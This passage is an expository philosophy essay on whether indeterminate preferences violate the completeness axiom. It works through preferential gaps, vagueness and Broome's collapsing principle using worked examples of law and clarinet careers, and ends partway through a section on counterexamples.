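# Indeterminate preferences and the completeness axiom

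## Two ways of having no clear preference

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. One of its standard axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. People often seem to break this axiom. Someone deciding between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist may think it over for months and still be unable to say that they prefer either one or that they are indifferent.

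Such a person's preferences may have a gap, where no comparison between the two careers holds. Or the person may rank the careers, but only vaguely, much as it can be vague whether a man of middling height is tall. The philosopher John Broome raised the same question about goodness, and argued that when neither of two things seems better, this is because "better than" is vague. For preference, the answer affects whether completeness fails, because an agent with a gap violates the axiom, while one with a vague ranking may satisfy it.

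### The preference relations and the axioms

The basic relation is weak preference. "X ≿ Y" means that the agent finds X at least as preferred as Y. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of the standard theory, defines three further relations from it:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y, and not Y ≿ X.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

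For any pair, exactly one of X ≻ Y, Y ≻ X, X ∼ Y and X ∥ Y holds. Completeness is the axiom that X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X for all X and Y, so it rules out gaps (X ∥ Y) and allows the other three relations. (When X and Y are the same option, it gives X ≿ X.) Indifference is a definite result of comparing two options, and an agent can be indifferent between any number of options without violating completeness.

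Most choices carry risk, so the theory applies these relations to prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, where a final outcome is a description of everything the agent cares about. Write XpZ for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in their treatise of 1944 on the theory of games, derived numerical utility from axioms on such preferences. In the form now usual there are four:

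- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: for every Z and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

Independence means that mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into two options doesn't change how the two compare. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, settles a comparison. For example, an agent who prefers a holiday to an evening at home, and an evening at home to a broken leg, will accept some tiny risk of the broken leg to get the holiday.

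The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns agents who satisfy all four axioms, over prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. For each such agent there is a function u, which assigns a real number to every outcome o, such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in X. The agent ranks prospects by expected utility. The function is also unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit: any other function v that represents the same preferences in this way has the form v = a·u + b, with a greater than 0. Suppose we give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst.

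According to Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, the axioms entail that the utility function exists and is unique, and the existence of the function entails the axioms. Completeness follows from the function because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so an agent who ranks prospects by assigning each a single number can rank any two of them. In deriving the function from the axioms, Peterson uses completeness at the start of the proof to establish that there is a best and a worst prize.

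### Early doubts about completeness

In the appendix they added to the second edition of their treatise, von Neumann and Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether the idealisation of treating completeness as valid was "appropriate or even convenient". One could reply that all theories idealise.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He granted that other axioms also describe real people badly, but he thought that completeness, unlike them, is hard to accept even as a standard that rational people ought to meet. Some of the comparisons it requires involve highly hypothetical situations that the agent will never face, and the agent may feel unable to reach an honest decision about them. Others are too complex for intuition to handle. Aumann then developed a theory of utility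 parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume completeness.

In one of Aumann's examples, which Gustafsson retells, an agent prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is the likely result, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. Completeness and continuity together imply that the agent is indifferent at an exact probability of coffee, where the preference switches from the lottery to the cocoa. On Aumann's view, there need not be such a probability, and there may instead be a range of probabilities at which the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

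Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, distinguish two claims called completeness. The weaker is that all rational agents have complete preferences, and the stronger is that all agents do, rational or not. Most writers on incomplete preferences assume that the stronger claim is false and debate whether rationality requires complete preferences. Dorr and colleagues are unusual in accepting the stronger claim.

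### The small-improvement argument

Someone who cannot choose between two careers might just be indifferent and slow to notice it, so unease about hypothetical cases does not alone show that anyone has a gap in their preferences. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule out indifference. Dorr and colleagues trace it to Ronald de Sousa, who published it in 1974. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang later gave well-known versions about value.

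Suppose that an agent cares about two features of a career, pay and fulfilment, and scores each on a scale from 0 to 10. Law, L, has pay 8 and fulfilment 4. The clarinet, C, has pay 4 and fulfilment 8. There is also an improved law career, L+, exactly like L except that its pay is 8.5. The utility of a career is

w × pay + (1 − w) × fulfilment,

where w is the weight that the agent gives to pay. Nothing about the agent fixes w beyond its lying strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The utilities then come to 4 + 4w for L, 8 − 4w for C and 4 + 4.5w for L+. Four of the permitted weights give these results:

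| Weight on pay (w) | L | C | L+ | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 5.68 | 6.32 | 5.89 | C ≻ L+ ≻ L |
| 0.48 | 5.92 | 6.08 | 6.16 | L+ ≻ C ≻ L |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.25 | L+ ≻ L ∼ C |
| 0.58 | 6.32 | 5.68 | 6.61 | L+ ≻ L ≻ C |

L+ beats L by 0.5w at every weight. L beats C only when w is above 0.5, and L+ beats C only when w is above 8/17 (about 0.47). The higher pay lowers the threshold slightly, but the threshold stays within the permitted range.

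Applied to this agent, the argument goes as follows.

1. The agent does not prefer L to C, and does not prefer C to L.
2. The agent prefers L+ to L.
3. The agent does not prefer L+ to C.
4. If the agent were indifferent between L and C, it would prefer to C anything that it prefers to L.
5. So if the agent were indifferent between L and C, it would prefer L+ to C, which it does not. It is not indifferent.
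6. Since it prefers neither and is not indifferent, it has a preferential gap between L and C.

By transitivity, someone who is indifferent between two options must prefer any improvement on one of them to the other. Suppose that L ∼ C and L+ ≻ L. Then L+ ≿ L and L ≿ C, so L+ ≿ C. If C ≿ L+ also held, then L ≿ C and C ≿ L+ would give L ≿ L+, which contradicts L+ ≻ L. So L+ ≻ C. Gustafsson notes that Broome builds a similar condition into the meaning of "equally good", so that two things are equally good only if whatever is better or worse than one of them is correspondingly better or worse than the other.

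Raz used the same pattern as a "mark of incommensurability". Two valuable options have this mark when neither is better than the other and a third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not better than the other. Chang accepts that in such cases neither option is better and the two are not equally good, but she argues that they still stand in a positive relation, which she calls parity.

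Gustafsson observes that if we replace every indifference in the preferences of an agent who satisfies expected utility theory with a gap, the new preferences violate completeness but are equivalent in practice to the old ones, and the agent is no easier to exploit. Small changes to the options are therefore needed to distinguish a gap from indifference. Gustafsson stipulates that a gap remains after at least some souring of at least one of the options. A souring is a version of an option that is slightly worse in a respect the agent definitely cares about. A sweetening is a version that is slightly better in such a respect, as L+ is of L.

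Some changes can close a gap, however. With fulfilment held at 4, a law career with pay k beats the clarinet exactly when w is above 4/k. At pay 10 that threshold is 0.4, so law wins on every permitted weight, while the clarinet wins on every permitted weight if pay is 6⅔ or below. The comparison is unsettled only when pay is between those two figures. This fits the view that Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, attributes to defenders of incomplete preferences, who usually hold that a great enough improvement in some respect typically produces a preference.

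The premises most open to doubt are the flat denials that the agent prefers L, or C, or L+. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the comparison. We still need to explain what that vagueness would be in the case of the two careers.

### A gap or an indeterminate ranking

The range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 can stand for either of two quite different conditions of the agent.

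Suppose the agent counts one career as at least as preferred as another only when the first does at least as well on every weight in the range. Then neither L ≿ C nor C ≿ L holds, because C does better at 0.42 and L does better at 0.58. The agent therefore has a gap between L and C, and by the same reasoning between L+ and C, while it prefers L+ to L. Gustafsson reports that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz models incomplete preferences along these lines, with an agent who is undecided between several complete rankings and has only the preferences those rankings share. Lederman describes a consumer of this sort, who has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. The consumer would gladly have one more of each, but when offered four apples for two oranges, finds neither the trade nor the present holdings at least as preferred as the other.

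On this reading, L ≻ C, C ≻ L and L ∼ C are each definitely false of the agent. Preferences that definitely contain at least one such gap are incomplete.

On the other reading, the agent weighs pay against fulfilment with a single weight, as anyone with a utility function does, but its thoughts and habits do not settle exactly which weight. The word "prefers" is then vague when applied to this agent. We can make it precise by picking any weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, such as 0.42, without misdescribing the agent. Philosophers call each admissible way of making a vague expression fully precise a sharpening, so each of these weights gives one sharpening of "prefers".

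Supervaluationism is a theory of vagueness built on this idea. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. If any cut-off for "tall" between 1.75 and 1.82 metres is admissible, then "he is tall" is indeterminate for a man 1.78 metres tall, because it is true on some cut-offs and false on others. But "he is tall or he is not tall" is definitely true, because it is true on every cut-off, although neither half of it is definitely true.

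The careers work in the same way. "L ≻ C" is true only for weights above 0.5, "C ≻ L" only for weights below 0.5, and "L ∼ C" only at exactly 0.5, so none of the three sentences is definitely true. But at each weight, one of them is true, because the utility of L is greater than, less than or equal to the utility of C. So "L ≻ C or C ≻ L or L ∼ C" is definitely true. An agent's preferences are indeterminate when, as here, there is some pair of options for which it is not definite whether the agent prefers the first, prefers the second or is indifferent.

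Supervaluationism thus gives up the familiar assumption that a true disjunction always has a true disjunct. The question "which of the three is it?" has no correct answer, even though "it is one of the three" is true. Some people find this hard to accept. But the theory preserves the connections between vague claims. "The agent prefers L+ to L" is true on every sharpening, so it is definite. So is "if the agent prefers L to C, it prefers L+ to C", since every weight above 0.5 is also above 8/17. And no sharpening makes the agent indifferent both between L and C and between L+ and C, so a small improvement still breaks indifference on any sharpening where it occurs.

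If the agent has a gap, "L ≿ C or C ≿ L" is definitely false, and so is the completeness axiom. If the agent's preferences are instead indeterminate in the way just described, the same sentence is definitely true, because it is true on every weight. If we extend the example to prospects, and the agent ranks them by expected utility on each weight, then every sharpening satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and has its own utility function, but it is not definite which of these functions is the agent's.

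Epistemicism, a rival to supervaluationism, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, there is an exact weight, and exactly one of the three relations holds between L and C. Dorr and colleagues similarly suggest that people who find the small-improvement argument convincing have mistaken the lack of any known preference for the lack of any preference.

It is hard to tell from the agent's behavior which description is correct. With either a gap or an indeterminate ranking, the agent may hesitate between L and C, still hesitate when pay in law rises to 8.5, and take the law career without hesitation when pay reaches 10. If it has to choose before then, it will take one career or the other, which Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, whom Gustafsson cites, call picking, as opposed to choosing because of a preference. An observer who sees the agent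 take the clarinet career can't tell from that whether there was a gap. Lederman points to a related contrast between psychological preference, which it is natural to think of as incomplete, and preference inferred from choices, which is not.

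## Broome's standard configuration and the collapsing principle

We cannot tell from behaviour whether someone has a gap in their preferences or only a vague ranking, so we need other evidence. For the parallel question about goodness, Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, relied mainly on the logic of comparison. He meant his argument to cover every comparative, including "redder than" and "more impressive than" as well as "better than", and he writes "Fer than" for the comparative of any property F.

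Broome takes two principles about comparatives to be matters of logic. By asymmetry, if x is Fer than y, then y is not Fer than x. By transitivity, if x is Fer than y, it is also Fer than anything that y is Fer than. Both are conditionals, so neither implies that any two things are comparable, and someone who believes in gaps can accept both.

### The standard configuration

Even a comparative with many unclear cases has clear ones. Broome thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge, but the cathedral is definitely more impressive than Bath Abbey. We can therefore arrange churches in a chain, each more impressive than the next, from St Peter's down to the gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey, and compare each with Stonehenge. Broome judges St Peter's more impressive than Stonehenge, and Stonehenge more impressive than the chapel. For some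 churches between those two, it is indeterminate whether they are more impressive than Stonehenge.

A standard configuration is an idealised version of this arrangement. It has a chain of things that form a continuum, each Fer than everything below it, and one fixed thing outside the chain, which Broome calls the standard. Things at the top of the chain are Fer than the standard, and the standard is Fer than things at the bottom. In his colour example, the chain is a band running smoothly from red through orange to yellow, and the standard is a reddish-purple patch. In his career example, the chain is a secure career whose income varies from very high to very low, and the standard is a life of travel and adventure. The continuum may be imaginary, so the missing churches need not exist.

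The standard must be similar enough to the items in the chain that it can be compared with some of them. Broome leaves it open whether anyone could compare churches with Cantor's proof that the real numbers are uncountable. In *Instances of Indeterminacy*, Piggins and Salles (2007) expect that, where comparison is possible, the indeterminate zone will be wide for unlike things, such as churches and Stonehenge, and narrow for like things, such as two applicants for the same university post.

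The law and clarinet careers also fit this form. The standard is C, the clarinet career with pay 4 and fulfilment 8. The chain consists of law careers with fulfilment 4 and pay rising continuously from 0 to 12, slightly above the earlier maximum. Suppose for now that the utilities measure how good each career would be for the person, and that the correct weight on pay, w, is unsettled between 0.4 and 0.6. As before, law at pay k is better than C exactly when w is above 4/k.

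| Pay in law (k) | Law is better when w is above | Result on the permitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.364 | Law better on all |
| 10 | 0.400 | Law better on all |
| 9.5 | 0.421 | Depends on the weight |
| 8 | 0.500 | Depends on the weight |
| 7 | 0.571 | Depends on the weight |
| 6⅔ | 0.600 | Clarinet better on all |
| 5 | 0.800 | Clarinet better on all |

The indeterminate zone lies between pay 6⅔ and pay 10, and its width depends on how unsettled the weight is. If w had to lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the zone would narrow to between about 7.27 and 8.89. Piggins and Salles construct a similar chain from the economist Amartya Sen's work on well-being, using a range of weights on two achievements, such as health and literacy.

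At most one member of the chain can be exactly as good as the standard. If law at pay 8 were exactly as good as C, every law career with higher pay would be better than C and every one with lower pay would be worse, so there would be no zone. This is the small-improvement argument applied to a continuum of improvements. If w were exactly 0.5, only law at pay 8 would be neither better nor worse than C, and there would be no indeterminacy. Broome assumes that whenever only one such point exists, it is equal to the standard. He admits that he has no argument for this assumption and says only that he can think of no counterexample.

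### Hard and soft indeterminacy

Broome distinguishes two possibilities for the careers inside the zone. A comparative has hard indeterminacy if, for more than one point in the chain, it is definite that the point is not Fer than the standard and that the standard is not Fer than the point. These points are definitely not equal to the standard either, since at most one point could equal it, and only if there were no zone. A comparative has soft indeterminacy if, for every point in the zone, it is vague whether the point is Fer than the standard and vague whether the standard is Fer than the point. In 1997 Broome stated both definitions in terms of truth and falsity. On the supervaluationist theory, "false" amounts to "definitely not".

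In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome renamed these "hard" and "soft" incommensurateness and distinguished two borderlines in the chain. One contains the points that are borderline cases of being better than the standard, and the other contains the borderline cases of being worse. He describes three possible arrangements. In matching vagueness, the borderlines coincide. In overlapping vagueness, they share some points but not all. In non-overlapping vagueness, they share no points, and any point between them is definitely neither better nor worse than the standard.

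We can produce each pattern in the law careers by changing what is vague about the weights.

- **Matching.** One weight counts, and it is vague which weight between 0.4 and 0.6 it is.
- **Overlapping.** One career is better than another only if it wins on every weight in a band 0.05 wide, and it is vague where between 0.4 and 0.6 the band lies.
- **Non-overlapping.** One career is better than another only if it wins on every weight in a band centred on 0.5, and it is vague how far the band extends, from 0.05 to 0.1 on each side.

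| Pattern | Pay at which law is borderline better | Pay at which C is borderline better | Pay at which definitely neither is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 6.67 to 10 | 6.67 to 10 | None |
| Overlapping | 7.27 to 10 | 6.67 to 8.89 | None |
| Non-overlapping | 8.89 to 10 | 6.67 to 7.27 | 7.27 to 8.89 |

Broome's main argument is against non-overlapping vagueness, which combines a real gap in the middle of the chain with vague edges. The chain then has five zones: better, borderline better, neither, borderline worse and worse. This looks like a sensible compromise, and Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, describes it as a natural proposal for someone who believes in gaps and also thinks that "better than" is vague.

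### The collapsing principle and the proof

The argument depends on what Broome calls the collapsing principle. Its special version, stated with "definitely", is:

If Y is definitely not Fer than X, and X is not definitely not Fer than Y, then X is definitely Fer than Y.

"X is not definitely not Fer than Y" means only that the claim that X is Fer than Y has not been ruled out. So if the claim that Y is Fer than X is ruled out, and the claim that X is Fer than Y is not, then X is definitely Fer than Y.

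Now suppose the chain of law careers has a hard zone with a vague upper border. Let X be a law career on that border, such as the one with pay 9.5 in the non-overlapping pattern.

1. C is definitely not better than X. This is true of every law career in the hard zone and of every one above it, and X definitely belongs to one or the other.
2. X is not definitely better than C. If it were, it would be above the border.
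3. X is not definitely not better than C. If X were definitely not better, then, given line 1, it would be squarely inside the hard zone.
4. By the collapsing principle, lines 1 and 3 imply that X is definitely better than C.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 2, so no law career lies on a vague upper border.

The same reasoning, with law and the clarinet exchanged, rules out a vague lower border, so if there is a hard zone, both of its borders are sharp.

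The principle also excludes overlapping vagueness. In that pattern, C is definitely not better than law at pay 9.5, since no position of the band makes C better at any pay above 8.89. Some positions do make law better, so the principle requires law at 9.5 to be definitely better, but in this pattern it is only borderline better. Constantinescu accordingly treats the special version as equivalent to the symmetry claim that it is vague whether x is Fer than y if and only if it is vague whether y is Fer than x.

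The principle does not exclude a hard zone with sharp borders. Suppose that one career is better than another exactly when it wins on every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and that those limits are not vague. Law is then definitely better than C at pay 10 and definitely not better at any lower pay. Every comparison in the chain is definitely true or definitely false, so anything not ruled out is already definitely true, and the collapsing principle holds trivially. *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, by the philosopher Luke Elson, says that we must therefore accept either gaps or vagueness, but cannot have both. The paper goes on to reject the principle.

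### Why Broome thinks the borders are vague

To get from this choice to soft indeterminacy, Broome also needs the premise that the indeterminate comparatives of ordinary language do not have sharp borders. If "better than C" had a hard zone, then as we gradually reduced the lawyer's pay, law would go from being better than the clarinet to definitely not being better at an exact level of pay. He finds such a sharp border implausible for careers, colours and churches.

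It seems plain to Broome that no patch in a band from red to yellow is the last red one. He finds "redder than the standard" less clear, because it sometimes has a sharp boundary. If the standard exactly matches some patch in the band, every patch above the match is redder than the standard and no patch below it is. But when the standard is reddish purple and matches nothing in the band, Broome knows no way of detecting where a sharp transition would fall, and he doesn't believe that redness could have an undetectable boundary of this kind. Epistemicists believe that every vague word has such a boundary, so this step would not persuade them. Elson notes that the collapsing principle, as formulated, is empty or trivial anyway if epistemicism is correct.

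Some comparatives are sharp although the adjectives they come from are vague. Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, contrasts "taller than", which is exact because height has a single scale, with "balder than", which depends on the number of hairs, their thickness and density, and how much of the scalp they cover. He imagines a series of photographs of Churchill, each showing him with one hair fewer than the last, and compares each with a picture of Gandhi from the late 1920s, when Gandhi still had short, thinning hair. Gandhi is definitely balder than the young Churchill with a full head of hair, and definitely not balder than the Churchill with none. It is hard to believe that the loss of one particular hair changes whether Gandhi is balder. Comparing careers is similar, because pay and fulfilment have no common scale.

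Ruth Chang, who holds that such options are "on a par", accepts that comparatives can be vague but denies that this explains hard choices. According to Constantinescu (2011), she argues that we may toss a coin to decide whether to call a borderline bald man bald, but not to decide whether keeping a promise is better than bringing about great happiness. People who disagree about the promise have a substantive dispute. Constantinescu replies that this difference may come from what is at stake. Whether Jaffa Cakes are cakes or biscuits seems a matter for arbitrary stipulation, but British law charges VAT on chocolate-covered biscuits and not on cakes, so a court had to settle the question. Nobody thought a coin toss would do, even though the word "cake" was as vague as before. This reply weakens Chang's objection, but it gives no reason to think that every hard choice is a borderline case.

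The premise about vague borders completes the argument. "Better than" is indeterminate in some cases. If this indeterminacy were hard, its borders would be sharp. They are not sharp, so the indeterminacy is soft. Rabinowicz (2009) contests the link between hardness and sharpness in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, which offers a formal model of value that has room for both gaps and vagueness. In *Incommensurability as vagueness*, Elson (2017) reaches Broome's conclusion without using the collapsing principle.

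### The slightest asymmetry and the Canberra prize

Broome says he has only one real argument for the collapsing principle. If the claim that y is Fer than x is false and the reverse claim is not, x has a clear advantage over y. He thinks the slightest advantage is enough to make one thing Fer than another, just as one object is heavier than another if the scales tip even slightly towards it.

He supports this with a thought experiment. Canberra names its suburbs after great Australians, and each new suburb must go to the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. The candidates are Exe and Wye. You investigate and conclude that it is false that Wye is the greater Australian, but not false that Exe is. You might toss a coin if the two were equally great, or if they were definitely not equally great but neither was greater. In this case, Broome thinks, you need not hesitate, and it would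 be quite wrong to give the suburb to Wye. Since the prize is for being the greater Australian, he argues, the decision could not be so plain unless Exe was the greater. Whether anyone awards a prize can't affect which of them is greater, so the conclusion holds without the prize.

The verdict about the prize is persuasive, but it has a possible explanation other than Broome's. Suppose that Exe is greater on some sharpenings and neither is greater on the others. Then giving the suburb to Wye is a mistake on some sharpenings, but giving it to Exe is not a mistake on any. That would be reason enough to choose Exe without hesitation, even if it were vague whether Exe was greater.

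Chang has a different objection to the thought experiment. If the collapsing principle is true, your two initial judgments, that it is false that Wye is greater and that it is neither true nor false that Exe is greater, cannot both be correct, so they are a poor basis for any conclusion about Exe. In Constantinescu's (2011) reconstruction, anyone who accepts the principle can reason from "not false that Exe is greater" to "true that Exe is greater", but can equally reason from "not true that Exe is greater" to "false that Exe is greater". The principle rules out the combination of judgments without favouring either way of correcting it.

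Constantinescu points out that the proof survives this, because it needs only the contradiction. But he concedes that a principle indifferent between the two corrections would lose much of its appeal, and he turns to Broome's general version:

If "x is Fer than y" is more true than "y is Fer than x", then x is Fer than y.

Broome intends "more true" to be neutral between theories of vagueness. A true statement is more true than a false one, and a statement that is neither true nor false is also more true than a false one, because it is less false. He applies the principle only to a comparison and its reverse. He does not think that a statement is true whenever it is more true than its negation, since someone may be more dead than alive without being dead. Constantinescu believes that the general version captures the advantage of a thing near the top of the chain, and so favours the conclusion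 that Exe is greater. But the general version is still a conditional, so one can also reason backwards through it. The preference for the forward direction has to come from the intuition that Exe's advantage is real, which is what the principle was meant to express. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, although he still thinks it may well be true in common cases.

### Inside a zone of soft indeterminacy

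The general version requires that, throughout a soft zone, "law is better than C" be neither more nor less true than "C is better than law". Otherwise the comparison would collapse into a definite one. Broome describes three types of soft indeterminacy that meet this condition.

In type (a), neither statement has a truth value within the zone. In type (b), both have the same intermediate value throughout the zone, perhaps "indefinite" or some fixed degree of truth. Neither type fits the intuition that "law is better" becomes more true as pay rises from 7 to 9.5.

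If we measure degrees of truth by numbers between 0 and 1, that intuition conflicts with the general version. Suppose the degree to which law is better is the share of the permitted range of weights on which it wins. At pay 9, law wins whenever w is above 0.444, which is about 78 per cent of the range, and C wins on the other 22 per cent. By the general version, law is then definitely better. One option is definitely better at every pay except 8, where the shares are equal, so the zone shrinks to a point. Piggins and Salles conclude that anyone who accepts the general version must give up degrees of truth that form a single numerical order.

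Broome's type (c) does not use such an order. He borrows the philosopher Adam Morton's idea that some degrees of truth are incomparable, and adds a rule for supervaluationists that he calls greatervaluation. Under this rule, one statement is truer than another if it is true on every sharpening that makes the other true, and on some sharpening that does not. "Law is better than C" is true at pay 8 when w is above 0.5 and at pay 9 when w is above 0.444, so it is truer at pay 9. But "law at pay 9 is better than C" and "C is better than law at pay 9" are true on entirely separate sets of weights, so the rule does not rank them. Each statement can therefore change steadily in truth along the chain without ever being truer than its reverse, and the indeterminacy does not collapse.

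Broome later withdrew greatervaluation as a general truth, after Henrik Andersson and Chang persuaded him that many properties have degrees that do not come from vagueness. Colours that are all definitely red, for example, still differ in how red they are. He kept the rule as an account of how vagueness can produce degrees, and used it in a second argument against hard zones. In a hard zone, law at pay 8.5 and law at pay 7.5 are both definitely neither better nor worse than C, so they stand in the same relation to it. But one would expect the better-paid job to compare more favourably with C, as it does in a soft zone. Broome calls this argument inconclusive, because a defender of gaps might find another source of degrees.

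Even type (c) doesn't explain why the truth of "law is better" drops abruptly at the top of the zone, from true to some degree that is not nearly true. Broome accepts this drop because he can't say that "law is better" is nearly true and "C is better" nearly false at pay 9.99, even though law is better than C there on every weight above about 0.4004. Something nearly true is plainly truer than something nearly false, so the general version of the collapsing principle would then make law definitely better at 9.99, which is supposed to be inside the zone.

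Broome's own account therefore still has a sharp boundary between the points where "this is better than the standard" is true and those where it is not. He finds this hard to believe and calls the implication "paradoxical", but defends it as less implausible than the border of a hard zone. At a hard zone's border the statement goes from true to false, while at a soft zone's it goes only from true to not true, and in type (c) it continues to become less true below the border. The remaining boundary limits what his argument can establish, because he rejected hard zones largely for their implausibly sharp borders, and the same objection applies in a milder form to the soft zones he prefers.

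### Orderings that seem to have hard gaps

Broome considers several possible examples of hard indeterminacy, the simplest of which he invented. One object is "mucheavier" than another if it is more than one kilogram heavier. Compared with a standard of 5 kilograms, every object from 4 to 6 kilograms is neither mucheavier nor less mucheavy, and this zone has sharp borders. Objects of 5.2 and 5.8 kilograms both lie in it, so they are not both equal to the standard in the required sense.

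Broome doubts that "mucheavier than" is a genuine comparative. It depends only on how heavy the objects are, and he sees no separate property of being mucheavy that they could have to different degrees. He regards the relation as a fragment of "heavier than", which is complete.

Broome says much the same about Pareto-betterness, which economists use to compare outcomes for a group. One outcome is Pareto-better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If each of two outcomes is better than the other for someone, neither is Pareto-better. Broome takes Pareto-betterness to be a sufficient condition for being better, not the comparative of a property called "Pareto-goodness".

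Broome argues that one person's good can sometimes be weighed against another's. If it never could, Pareto-betterness would be all there is to betterness, and "better than" would have hard indeterminacy. He imagines a piece of good fortune that could go to either of two people, neither of whom has any special claim to it. One is already so fortunate that she would scarcely benefit, while the other would escape severe poverty and live comfortably. Anyone who thinks that outcomes can be better or worse at all, he argues, must agree that it would be better if the poor person received it. Once we allow some weighing between people, there will be cases where the exact weights are unsettled.

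Sen's work is closer to the example of the two careers. Sen supposes that we can weigh different people's good only roughly, within a range of weights for each person. Each choice of weights gives a complete ranking of social arrangements, and Sen counts one arrangement as better than another if it ranks higher on all of them. This ordering is incomplete but not vague, so it looks like hard indeterminacy. But Broome notes that Sen gives no condition for one arrangement *not* to be better than another. If that also requires all the rankings to agree, then an arrangement that ranks higher on some weights and lower on others is neither definitely better nor definitely not better. Sen's incomplete ordering would then be a list of the definite cases of a vague relation. Piggins and Salles make the same point about Sen's treatment of "more unequal than", where each measure of inequality is a sharpening.

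Other writers say outright that neither of two options is better and that the two are not equally good. Broome cites an earlier book of his own as an example. He suggests that most of these writers could accept a weaker reading, on which it is not true that the first option is better, that the second is better, or that they are equally good. He grants that Raz deliberately rules this reading out.

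### What the sharpenings are like

Even if the indeterminacy is soft, it does not follow that one career is better or the two are equal, because a sharpening of "better than" has no vagueness but could still contain hard gaps. If no sharpening has gaps, then "one of these careers is better than the other, or they are equally good" is true on every sharpening and so definitely true. If some sharpenings have gaps, it is not definitely true.

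Broome proves that the sharpenings cannot all have gaps. On any one sharpening, as pay rises along the chain, C stops being better than law at a lower switch point, and law starts being better than C at an upper switch point. A gap is a stretch between the two points. Suppose every sharpening has a gap of at least some minimum length.

1. Every upper switch point lies within the soft zone or at its top.
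2. So every lower switch point is at least the minimum length below the top of the zone.
3. So some law careers just below the top of the zone are above every lower switch point.
4. On every sharpening, C is not better than these careers. Hence C is definitely not better than them.
5. But they are in a soft zone, where it must be vague whether C is better. This is a contradiction.

In the overlapping pattern, a band 0.05 wide could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and every position produces a gap. The highest lower switch point is at pay 8.89 and the top of the zone is at pay 10, so any law career with pay between these is definitely not worse than C but only borderline better. The collapsing principle, which the proof uses at line 5, rules this out. Broome sets aside as uninteresting the mathematical possibility of a series of sharpenings whose gaps shrink towards zero.

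The proof allows a mixed case. Suppose that each single weight between 0.4 and 0.6 gives one sharpening of "better than", and that on one additional sharpening a career is better only if it comes out better on all those weights. Both borderlines still run from 6⅔ to 10, so the vagueness is matching and the collapsing principle is satisfied. But for law at pay 8, the claim that one career is better or the two are equal is true on each single weight and false on the additional sharpening, so it would be vague whether the careers are comparable at all.

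Broome says that he cannot exclude such mixtures on logical grounds, but in his conclusion he writes that he can "plausibly rule it out on other grounds". He has found no certain case of hard indeterminacy even among artificial comparatives and very much doubts that natural ones include any, so he thinks it reasonable to doubt that any sharpening of a vague comparative has it. If he is right, every sharpening of "better than" is complete, and for any two careers in a standard configuration, it is definitely true that either one is better or they are equally good.

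This step is weaker than the proof before it. Sharpenings are artificial. Nobody ordinarily uses "tall" with a cut-off at exactly 1.80 metres, yet that cut-off may be an admissible way of making the word precise. So the fact that natural comparatives have no gaps is only limited evidence that no sharpening has them. Someone could accept the collapsing principle, and agree with Broome that "better than" is vague wherever it is indeterminate, without accepting that every pair of careers is comparable.

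## Counterexamples to the collapsing principle

Broome's argument against gaps with vague edges depends on the collapsing principle. A counterexample is a pair of things, X and Y, such that Y is definitely not better than X but it is vague whether X is better than Y. The principle implies that X is definitely better in such a case. Several philosophers have offered counterexamples, and Broome accepted one of them in 2022.

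### Features that may or may not count

In *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, Carlson (2004) compares two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal in every respect that clearly makes someone a good philosopher. Alf has more rhetorical skill, but Carlson suggests that our concept of a good philosopher may not settle whether this makes him better. Rhetorical skill certainly doesn't make a philosopher worse, so Beth is definitely not better than Alf. Alf is better if we sharpen "good philosopher" so that rhetorical skill counts, and the two are equally good if we sharpen it so that it doesn't. It is therefore vague whether Alf is better, although the collapsing principle implies that he definitely is. Carlson also compares two alarm clocks that differ only in that one is waterproof. Alarm clocks rarely get wet, so it may be vague whether the waterproof one is better.

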